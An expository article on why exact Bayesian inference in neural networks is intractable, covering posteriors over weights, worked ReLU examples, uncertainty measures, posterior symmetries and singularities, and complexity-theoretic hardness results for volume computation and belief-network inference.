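# Why exact Bayesian inference in neural networks is intractable, and how it is approximated

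## What does Bayesian inference compute in a neural network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Ordinary training searches for one good value of each number. Bayesian inference instead gives a probability to every possible setting of the numbers, with higher probabilities for settings that fit the training data and seemed plausible beforehand. It then predicts by averaging over all the settings, weighted by these probabilities. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed this treatment of neural networks in the 1990s. Its main attraction is that each prediction comes with a measure of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain that people may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, whereas a high stated uncertainty gives them a chance to step in. For nearly every useful network,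 however, the average can't be computed exactly.

In the simplest kind of network, a feedforward network, the input $x$ passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix $W_i$, adds a vector of constants $b_i$ (the biases), and applies a fixed nonlinear function $s_i$. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write this as

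$$l_0 = x, \qquad l_i = s_i(W_i\, l_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad f_w(x) = l_n .$$

The weights $w$ are all the entries of the matrices and bias vectors. A common choice for $s_i$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Bayes' rule needs two ingredients. The prior $p(w)$ is the probability of a setting of the weights before any data arrive; the usual default is an independent Gaussian, centred on zero, for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training outputs. For that to make sense the network's output has to stand for a probability distribution. A classifier's output already does, since it is a list of class probabilities. In regression the usual move is to let $f_w(x)$ be the mean of a Gaussian, whose variance represents noise. If the $N$ training examples are independent, the likelihood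 is a product with one factor per example:

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The posterior, the probability of the weights after the data, is then

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one. As Jospin and colleagues point out, ordinary training finds the weights with the highest likelihood by minimising the standard loss, and adding a penalty on large weights finds a peak of the posterior. A trained network is therefore a single point, roughly at a peak of the posterior, with no information about how wide that peak is or whether there are others.

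For a new input $x_*$, the Bayesian prediction is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw .$$

This is a second integral over all the weights. Knowing the evidence would not remove it, and it comes back with every new input.

### Weights and hidden states

The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the data do not include their values. In an ordinary deterministic network, the layer formula computes these values from $x$ and $w$, so the weights are the only unknowns.

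Some models do have random variables inside. In the models that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, consider, each observation arises in two steps. Chance first picks a hidden state $z$ from a prior $p(z)$, and then picks the observation $x$, say an image, from a distribution whose parameters a neural network may compute from $z$. Nobody sees $z$. To recover it from the image one has to apply Bayes' rule again, this time with the weights held fixed:

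$$p(z \mid x, w) = \frac{p(x \mid z, w)\,p(z)}{p(x \mid w)}, \qquad p(x \mid w) = \int p(x \mid z, w)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

The algebra is the same for weights and hidden states, so *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) calls both latent variables. But a training set of 60,000 images yields one posterior over the weights, to which every image contributes, and 60,000 separate posteriors over hidden states, each with its own evidence integral. Adding images narrows the posterior over the weights. Once the weights are fixed, it doesn't narrow the posterior over the hidden state of an image already in the set, because each new image brings its own unknown hidden state.

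Bayesian inference can also be applied to only the weights or only the hidden states. Kingma and Welling mostly look for a single best value of the weights and infer a distribution only for the hidden states $z$. Even so, they describe the integral over $z$ as intractable for a network with just one nonlinear hidden layer.

### A network with one weight

Zeng and Van den Broeck (2023), in *Collapsed Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, give an example small enough to do by hand. The network has one weight and computes $f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. Its posterior is uniform on $[-3, 3]$, so the density is $1/6$ everywhere in that range. (Such a posterior would arise from a uniform prior if every training input happened to be $x = 0$, where the output is zero whatever the weight, so that the data carry no information about $w$.)

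Take the new input $x = 1$. Every weight between $-3$ and $0$ gives an output of 0. Every positive weight gives an output equal to itself. The average prediction is

$$\int_{-3}^{0} 0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{6}\,dw + \int_{0}^{3} w \cdot \tfrac{1}{6}\,dw = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75 .$$

The posterior mean of the weight is $w = 0$, and the network with that weight predicts 0. Averaging the networks' outputs over the posterior gives a different result, because the ReLU zeroes the output for negative weights but not for positive ones. In a linear network, $f_w(x) = w \cdot x$, both calculations would give 0.

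The posterior also gives a spread of outputs. Half of the probability is on an output of exactly 0, and the other half is spread evenly between 0 and 3, so the variance of the output across the posterior is $1.5 - 0.75^2 = 0.9375$. The variance changes with the input. It is four times as large at $x = 2$ and zero at $x = 0$, where all the networks agree. A single trained network can't give this variance, whichever weight training found.

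For one weight, the integral takes one line of basic calculus. For larger networks, people usually replace it with an average over a finite number of weight settings drawn from the posterior. In the example, 100 independent draws would give the mean prediction with a typical error of about 0.1. The error shrinks as the number of draws grows and does not depend directly on the number of weights, which makes the method attractive for large networks. The hard part is drawing from the posterior.

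### Measuring the quality of an uncertainty estimate

The spread of 0.9375 comes from not knowing the weight. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves, which remains even when the weights are known exactly. For variances the two add up, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, show with the law of total variance:

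$$\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{w}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_* \mid x_*, w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Zeng and Van den Broeck consider a variant of the one-weight example in which the outputs also have Gaussian noise of variance 1. The total variance at $x = 1$ is then $1 + 0.9375 = 1.9375$.

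Classifiers need a different decomposition, usually based on entropy, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. Suppose two networks judge whether a picture shows a cat. If both give a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but over 90% of the entropy comes from their disagreement and is epistemic. The split depends on the choice of model. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, and Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is pure chance in a coarse model but predictable in one that tracks the die's motion closely enough.

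A model's stated uncertainty has to be checked on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be correct. The most common summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so its value depends on the choice of bins. More seriously, a model can be calibrated without making useful predictions. A forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling rainy days from dry ones.

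The log predictive density is harder to satisfy. It is the average log-probability that the model gives to the $M$ held-out outcomes,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p(y_j \mid x_j, D),$$

and higher is better. (Many papers give its negative, the negative log-likelihood.) In expectation no forecast beats the true distribution on this score, so hedging costs something and so does overconfidence. In the example with noise, suppose the outcome at $x = 1$ turns out to be 3. The single network at $w = 0$ scores $-5.42$ and the Bayesian average scores $-2.46$, a large gap. If the outcome is 0, the single network wins, $-0.92$ against $-1.26$. The average pays a modest price when the single network happens to be right and avoids a heavy penalty when it is badly wrong.

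Calibration and log predictive density judge predictions against the world. To judge an approximate posterior $q$ against the exact one $p$, the standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and the order of the distributions matters. Let $p$ be the uniform posterior on $[-3, 3]$ and let $q$ be uniform on $[0, 3]$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69, while $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is infinite, because $q$ gives zero probability to negative weights, which are possible under $p$. Closeness in weights can also be a poor guide to closeness in predictions. A $q$ that is uniform on $[-3, 0]$ has the same $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, but its average prediction at $x = 1$ is 0, while the average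 for the $q$ on $[0, 3]$ is 1.5. The exact answer is 0.75.

### What "intractable" means

Almost every paper on the subject calls the posterior intractable, and the word covers at least three situations that call for different responses.

Sometimes "intractable" means that an integral has no closed form, that is, no formula in standard functions. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) estimates a neural network's predictive integral from samples for this reason. On its own, the lack of a closed form is a mild problem. Zeng and Van den Broeck class the one-weight network with Gaussian noise as lacking a closed form, but a laptop can compute numerically that its predictive density at $y = 1$ is about 0.257.

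In other cases, "intractable" means that the known methods take exponential time. Blei and colleagues give the example of a model in which $n$ data points fall into $K$ clusters with unknown centres. The evidence is a sum over every way of assigning points to clusters. Each term is easy to compute, but there are $K^n$ of them, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$ for 3 clusters and 100 points. Zeng and Van den Broeck's direct method for ReLU networks has a similar problem, because it handles each pattern of active and inactive units separately. These counts apply to particular methods, and a better method might avoid them.

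In its strongest sense, "intractable" means proven to be hard in the worst case. Zeng and Van den Broeck note that integrating over flat-sided regions in many dimensions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast exact method for all such integrals would imply that P equals NP, which few expect. The result concerns the worst case, so the integral for a particular network may still be easy to compute.

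It also no longer implies, as many people assumed it did, that the cost must grow exponentially. In October 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic puzzle 3-SAT needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time for $n$ variables as roughly $2^{n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a #P-hard task. The refutations have no practical effect for now. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reports that neither offers an algorithm that anyone should run, and that one of the proved bounds beats trying every assignment only when the number of clauses has thousands of digits.

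Most of Bayes' rule takes little computation, which makes the posterior approachable despite these difficulties. The numerator, $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, is the unnormalised posterior. To evaluate it at one setting of the weights, a computer runs the network once over the training set, multiplies the resulting probabilities together, and multiplies by the prior density at those weights. Comparing two settings takes only two such evaluations, because the evidence, $p(D)$, cancels in the ratio of their posteriors. For example, if the one-weight network has a uniform prior on $[-3, 3]$ and a single noisy observation, $y = 3$ at $x = 1$, we can calculate that $w = 3$ is 90 times as probable as $w = -1$ without knowing $p(D)$.

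Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, identify the total, $p(D)$, as the key difficulty and attribute it to the number of dimensions. One network they discuss, the image classifier ResNet-18, has 11.2 million weights. Trying only two values for each weight would mean evaluating the numerator at $2^{11{,}200{,}000}$ points, a number with more than three million digits.

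## Why can the posterior over weights not be computed exactly?

The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because a linear model with 11.2 million weights has an exact posterior. Suppose each output is $w \cdot x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior of variance $\tau^2$. The logarithm of prior times likelihood is then

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

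Both terms are quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is a Gaussian, and standard formulas give its mean, its covariance and the evidence. A prior is conjugate to a likelihood when the posterior is in the same family as the prior, as it is here. With 50,000 training examples, exact predictions take roughly $3 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, which one graphics processor can do in minutes.

### How a nonlinear unit breaks the formula

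Putting the weight inside a ReLU gives the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, still with a single weight. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian of variance 1 and there is one observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, with noise of variance 1. For positive $w$, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-1}e^{-(w-1)^2}$, as in the linear model. For negative $w$, the output is always 0, so the likelihood is constant and the posterior is proportional to $e^{-2}e^{-w^2/2}$, which has the shape of the prior. The posterior therefore consists of pieces of two different Gaussians that meet at zero. The negative side has 22% of the probability, compared with 8% in the linear model.

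The evidence is still easy to compute for one weight. With many weights, it gets harder as the data grows. Each training example cuts a ReLU unit's weight space along the plane $w \cdot x_i = 0$, and the posterior has a different formula on each side. If the unit has at least as many weights as there are examples, $N$ examples can cut the space into $2^N$ pieces.

Smooth activations such as tanh have no kinks, but they cause a related problem. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, study a network with one hidden layer, activation $\psi$, fixed output weights $c_k$ and a uniform prior. They calculate how the log posterior curves as the weights move in a straight line. Let $t_{ik}$ be the number that enters unit $k$ on example $i$, and let $v_{ik}$ be the rate at which it changes along the line. The curvature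 is

$$\beta\sum_{i,k} e_i\,c_k\,v_{ik}^2\,\psi''(t_{ik}) \;-\; \beta\sum_i\Big(\sum_k c_k\,v_{ik}\,\psi'(t_{ik})\Big)^2 .$$

Here $\beta$ is one over the noise variance and $e_i$ is the error on example $i$. The part with $\psi'$ is never positive. In a linear network $\psi''$ is zero, so the log posterior curves downward everywhere (the posterior is log-concave) and has a single peak. With a curved activation, the part with $\psi''$ can be positive wherever the network misfits the data, so a single peak is no longer guaranteed. Log-concavity is also the most common condition for proving that sampling is fast. McDonald and Barron recover it for some wide networks by adding auxiliary variables.

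Depth makes the posterior non-Gaussian even without nonlinear activations. The squared error of a network that computes $w_2 w_1 x$ contains $(w_1 w_2)^2$, a term of fourth degree in the weights.

One approach is to look for a larger family of distributions that contains the posterior. Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues (2022) do this in *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions* for models such as tobit regression, where the outcome is a noisy linear function of the inputs with negative values replaced by zero. This is close to a single ReLU unit, except that the noise is added before the ReLU rather than after. They prove that the posterior belongs to the unified skew-normal family, which extends the Gaussian to lopsided shapes. But its normalising constant is a Gaussian probability in as many dimensions as there are outcomes at zero, so for a data set with 10,000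 zeros, the closed-form posterior contains a 10,000-dimensional integral.

### The cost of a grid

Without a formula, summing prior times likelihood over a grid of weight values takes too many evaluations even for a small network. A network with one input, 33 hidden units and one output has 100 weights, including biases, so ten grid points per weight require $10^{100}$ evaluations. At $10^{18}$ evaluations a second, this would take $10^{82}$ seconds, while the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

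Replacing the grid with random draws from the prior doesn't help much. If the data rule out only half of the plausible range of each of the 100 weights, then only one draw in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, lands where the posterior is high, and nearly all the others contribute almost nothing to the average. Averaging over draws works well in high dimensions only when the draws come from the posterior or something close to it. A workable method must therefore find the region of high posterior probability and move about inside it, so the region's shape matters.

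### Many peaks

Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. With tanh units, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, because $\tanh(-a) = -\tanh(a)$. A layer of $K$ tanh units therefore has $K! \cdot 2^K$ equivalent settings, about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ for $K = 16$. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives $2.6 \times 10^{54}$ for three such layers and $1.3 \times 10^{254}$ for one layer of 128 units. Under the usual Gaussian prior, all the copies have the same posterior density, so one peak implies an enormous number of others.

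Having this many copies is less of a problem than it appears. Wiese and colleagues prove that the weight space can be divided into equivalent parts, one per copy, and that any one part gives the full predictive distribution. A method that finds only one copy therefore loses nothing in its predictions. The evidence computed from one copy must be multiplied by the number of copies, which adds about 41.8 to its logarithm for $K = 16$.

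The copies cause problems for methods that average weights instead of outputs. Each weight into or out of a tanh unit cancels with its sign-flipped copy, so its posterior mean is exactly zero, and a network with those mean weights gives the same output for every input. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) also counts a sampler's visits to equivalent modes as wasted computation.

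Modes that encode different functions are a more serious problem. Wiese and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with three tanh units on small synthetic data sets, then mapped all the samples onto one of the posterior's symmetric copies. On one data set, a single mode remained. On another, three remained, and each gave a different curve through the data. A Gaussian fitted around one of them would miss the other two.

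Wiese and colleagues estimate how many independent Markov chains (random walks through the weights) are needed to find every distinct mode. In their example, each chain lands in one of three modes, with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Their general bound shows that 1,274 chains are enough to find all three with 99% probability, but it is very loose, since a direct calculation gives 56. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of copies. For a large network, however, nobody can determine the probabilities or the number of distinct modes in advance.

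Some evidence suggests that the modes become connected as networks grow. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, found that the sampled weights of small networks formed separate clumps, while those of larger networks formed smooth, connected shapes. The log predictive density stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, both for a fully connected network and for a convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the chains covered the posterior, because a region that none of them reached can't affect the score.

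A smoother posterior is not necessarily easier to sample. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) found that as networks became more complex, fewer chains outperformed a linear model, even with tanh units. The paper also points out that modes are rarely strictly disconnected. The probability between them is low rather than zero, and whether a sampler can cross depends on the prior, the data and the sampler.

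### Flat and singular directions

Each ReLU unit has infinitely many equivalent weight settings, because multiplying the weights into the unit by any positive $c$ and dividing the weights out of it by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. In the network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, for example, the settings $(1, 2)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 0.5)$ all give the same function. The likelihood is therefore constant along a curve of settings, but a Gaussian prior varies along that curve and is highest where the two weights are equal in size, here $\sqrt{2}$ each.

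Spare units add directions in which both the prior and the likelihood are flat. Kobialka and colleagues explain that a unit can be replaced by two copies of itself, with all the weights of one scaled by $\sqrt{\rho}$ and all the weights of the other by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The function and the sum of squared weights are the same for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The high-probability region of such a network is a curved surface, so no single Gaussian matches it.

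Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is the general theory of this behaviour. It starts from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's predicted distribution changes as the weights move in each direction. A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and this matrix has no direction of zero change; otherwise it is singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) shows that feedforward ReLU networks are singular, and that the matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

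This matters because regular models get easier as data accumulate. Their posterior approaches a Gaussian, and the log evidence falls behind the log-likelihood of the best fit by about $\frac{d}{2}\log N$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For singular models, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the gap as

$$\lambda \log N - (m-1)\log\log N$$

plus an error that stays bounded as $N$ grows. The number $\lambda$, the real log canonical threshold, is at most $d/2$. It plays the part of half the effective number of weights, and $m$ is a whole number that also depends on the geometry.

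A network with two weights shows how large the difference can be. Let the model be $w_1 w_2 x$, with a uniform prior between $-1$ and $1$ on each weight and noise of variance 1, and let the true slope be zero. The weights that fit perfectly form a cross, $w_1 = 0$ or $w_2 = 0$. After 10,000 observations at $x = 1$, ignoring the random noise in the data, the evidence is about 0.066 times the likelihood of the true function. For a linear model with two separate slopes, each measured 10,000 times, the ratio is about 0.00016. At the centre of the cross every second derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, so a Gaussian whose width comes from the curvature there would be infinitely wide. The formula with $\lambda$ describes this case correctly, but only up to a bounded error, so it never gives the exact evidence.

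### Cutting the integral into activation regions

Suppose that someone did hand over the exact posterior in a simple form. The predictive integral would remain. For a ReLU network, Zeng and Van den Broeck split it up as follows. Fix the input $x$, and let $r_i(w)$ be the number that enters ReLU unit $i$, for $i = 1, \dots, R$. Each unit is either active ($r_i \ge 0$) or inactive ($r_i \le 0$), so a string $B$ of $R$ zeros and ones describes the state of the whole network. Let $P_B$ be the set of weights that produce the pattern $B$. Every setting of the weights belongs to one such set, apart from boundaries that have no volume, and so

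$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{B \in \{0,1\}^R}\int_{P_B} p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw .$$

Inside a region, each ReLU either always passes its input on or always outputs zero, so there are no kinks. If each $r_i$ is linear in the weights, each condition keeps one side of a hyperplane, and $P_B$ is a polytope, a region with flat sides. Zeng and Van den Broeck treat all the $r_i$ as linear, which is correct when the weights of only one layer vary. If two layers vary, the input to a later unit contains products such as $w_3 w_1 x$, and the boundaries curve. Their practical algorithm stays within the one-layer case because it samples most of the weights and integrates exactly over only a few near the output.

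With $R$ units there can be $2^R$ regions, about $10^{30}$ for 100 units, but some quantities are less difficult to compute than one would expect from this number. The mean prediction of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over units, and each unit has only two states, so $2R$ integrals are enough if the posterior for each unit's own weights is known.

### Why exact volumes are hard

Even one of those integrals can be hard. Suppose a single unit has $n$ weights whose posterior is uniform on the cube $[0,1]^n$, positive whole-number inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and bias $-b$. The unit is inactive when $a \cdot w \le b$, and the probability of this is the volume of the part of the cube where the inequality holds. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing this volume exactly is #P-hard, as Gunluk (2026) recounts in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*.

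The class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions can be checked quickly, while the more familiar class NP covers only whether a solution exists. One standard #P-hard problem is to count the subsets of $n$ whole numbers whose sum is at most a given limit.

The volume of the sliced cube contains the answer to that counting question. Each corner of the cube corresponds to a subset $S$ of the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, with sum $a(S)$, and the volume is

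$$V(b) = \frac{1}{n!\,a_1\cdots a_n}\sum_{S:\,a(S)\le b}(-1)^{|S|}\,\big(b - a(S)\big)^n .$$

For $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = 2$ this gives $(4 - 1 - 0)/4 = 0.75$. As $b$ moves between two neighbouring whole numbers, $V$ is a polynomial of degree $n$. Its leading coefficient, up to a known factor, is the number of even-sized subsets with sums below the limit minus the number of odd-sized ones. Exact volumes at $n+1$ such values of $b$ determine the polynomial and therefore this coefficient. To get rid of the minus signs, one can add a large number $M$ to every $a_i$. Subsets of size $k$ then have sums just above $kM$, well away from those of other sizes, so each size can be counted separately. In total, $2(n+1)^2$ exact volumes solve the counting problem.

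This argument depends on requiring an exact answer and on using the cube. If the posterior were a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $a \cdot w$ would be a one-dimensional Gaussian, and a single evaluation of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ would give the same probability, $\Phi\big((b - a\cdot\mu)/\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}\big)$.

For the cube, Gunluk gives a deterministic algorithm that approximates the volume within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ in about $n^3/\varepsilon$ operations, up to logarithmic factors. Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan showed in 1989 that a randomised algorithm can approximate the volume of any convex body, meaning one without dents or holes, in polynomial time. The original running time grew roughly as $n^{23}$, and *The Distribution Function of the Longest Path Length in Constant Treewidth DAGs* (2019) reports that later work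 reduced this to about $n^3$ for well-rounded bodies. Randomness is essential when an algorithm can only test whether a given point is inside the body, because no deterministic polynomial-time method can then guarantee an answer within even a factor of $1.999^n$.

These methods also work for log-concave distributions, but a neural network's posterior is usually not log-concave, so their guarantees do not apply.

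### Does the hardness apply to real networks?

Even approximating the posterior over a neural network's weights can be computationally hard. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, all threshold units that output only 0 or 1. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights classifies a given training set perfectly.

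Their theorem concerns training, but it also implies that approximating the evidence for this network is NP-hard in the worst case. Suppose the likelihood gives each label a tiny probability $\delta$ of being wrong. If no setting fits all the examples, every setting has a likelihood of at most $\delta$, so the evidence is at most $\delta$. If some setting does fit, a small region around it fits too, and the evidence is at least the prior probability of that region times $(1-\delta)^N$. The number of digits in the training data gives a lower bound on that prior probability, so one can choose $\delta$ far below it. An estimate of the evidence accurate to within a factor of two would then be enough to determine whether a perfect fit exists.

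Blum and Rivest's hardness result covers threshold units, as *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) notes, though some authors also credit them with the hardness of training ReLU networks. The 2018 paper proves separately that finding the least-squares weights is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), training remains NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed. With one hidden layer, training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

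All these proofs build a training set around a puzzle and give the network barely enough units to solve it. The networks people use are usually much larger than their data require, and gradient descent routinely fits them. The proofs cover only the worst case, so they leave open whether the posterior of one of these larger networks is hard to compute. Easy training doesn't settle the question, because finding one good setting of the weights is a much smaller task than averaging over all settings.

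*Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) encodes logic formulas as ReLU networks and derives limits on how fast any algorithm can integrate a network over its inputs. The proofs of these limits assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026, so the strong version is false too. The encoding is still valid, so the integration problem is still NP-hard, but the precise limits no longer follow.

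*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes sampling a deep network's posterior as a formidable task that becomes feasible only because the quantities of interest, such as the average error on new data, are low-dimensional summaries. Even then, it warns of systematic bias when the noise level is low and there are many training examples per hidden unit, because the sampling chains may not converge in a feasible time.

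## Why are hidden states hard to infer?

Even after training has fixed the weights, a model with random hidden variables requires us to infer which hidden states produced each example. These states are often binary, so the posterior has no curved ridges or singular points, and the evidence is a finite sum instead of an integral. But with $m$ binary hidden states, the sum has $2^m$ terms, about $10^{30}$ for $m = 100$, and unless P equals NP, no fast method can compute it for every network.

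### Belief networks and Boltzmann machines

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, consists of random variables and arrows between them that never form a cycle. The parents of a variable are the variables whose arrows point at it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every setting of its parents, and multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete setting:

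$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid \text{parents of } s_i).$$

*Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) names medical diagnosis as the main use in decision support. In diagnosis, the hidden variables might be diseases and the observed variables symptoms.

Radford Neal's 1992 sigmoid belief network replaces the tables with the formula of a neural unit. Each unit $i$ has a state $s_i$ of 0 (off) or 1 (on), and it is on with probability $\sigma\big(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j\big)$, where the sum runs over its parents and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. For a unit with 100 parents, a table would need $2^{100}$ rows, while the formula needs 101 numbers.

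In a Boltzmann machine, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in the 1980s, the connections have no direction. Every joint setting has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the score:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{C}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big).$$

The constant $C$ is the sum of the exponentials over all settings of all units, observed and hidden. A belief network needs no such constant, because each factor in its product sums to one.

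### Explaining away

Suppose a patient has infection A with probability 0.1 and, independently, infection B with probability 0.1. The patient has a fever exactly when at least one infection is present. Before we check for fever, the probability of neither infection is 0.81, of A alone 0.09, of B alone 0.09, and of both 0.01. A fever rules out the first case, and the other three have a total probability of 0.19. Dividing their probabilities by 0.19 gives the posterior, in which each infection has probability $0.1/0.19 \approx 0.526$.

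The two infections were independent before the observation, and they aren't afterwards. If a test then confirms B, the probability of A drops from 0.526 back to 0.1, because B already accounts for the fever. If the test rules out B, A becomes certain. Researchers call this effect explaining away. It means that the separate probabilities don't determine the posterior, as multiplying them shows:

| Infections | Exact posterior | Product of the separate probabilities |
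|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.224 |
| A alone | 0.474 | 0.249 |
| B alone | 0.474 | 0.249 |
| Both | 0.053 | 0.277 |

The product gives more than a fifth of its probability to a case that the fever rules out, and it makes "both" about five times too likely. A sigmoid unit behaves almost the same way. With a bias of $-10$ and a weight of 20 from each cause, it turns on with probability 0.00005 when both causes are absent and almost certainly when either is present, so the exact posterior probability of "neither" is about 0.0002. Mean-field fits treat the unknowns as independent, so they cannot match this posterior exactly.

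Inference becomes hard when there are many symptoms and they share causes. With a single symptom it is easy, even though observing the symptom makes its possible causes dependent. If 30 independent infections each have a prior probability of 0.1 and any of them causes fever, the probability of no fever is $0.9^{30}$, and each infection's posterior probability given fever is $0.1/(1-0.9^{30})$, or 0.104. With many symptoms, each one that appears makes its possible causes dependent, and soon revising the probability of one disease changes the probabilities of nearly all the others.

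### Inference as counting

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, use a puzzle with three on/off switches, in which switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. The puzzle becomes a belief network if each switch is a hidden fair coin and each rule is an observed unit that comes on exactly when the rule holds. Five of the eight settings obey both rules: the four with switch 2 on, and the one with only switches 1 and 3 on. The evidence, which is the probability that both observed units are on, is therefore $5/8$. Given that both are on, the posterior is uniform over the five solutions, so switch 2 is on with probability $4/5$ and each of the other two with probability $3/5$.

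The same translation works for any number $n$ of switches, and for rules that a switch can satisfy by being off. The evidence is then the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. It is positive exactly when a solution exists, so a fast method for computing it would quickly solve 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete puzzle, in which each rule mentions at most three switches. Gregory Cooper used essentially this argument in 1990 to prove that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

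Exact inference is #P-hard because its result gives the number of solutions, not just whether any exist. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate* (Long and Servedio, 2010) cites a 1994 result by Michael Kearns and colleagues about networks in which each observed bit is on when at least one of three hidden fair coins is heads. Setting every coin to heads always satisfies rules of this kind, yet computing the exact probability of an observation is #P-hard. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proved that counting stays intractable even if every rule is short and every variable appears in only a few rules.

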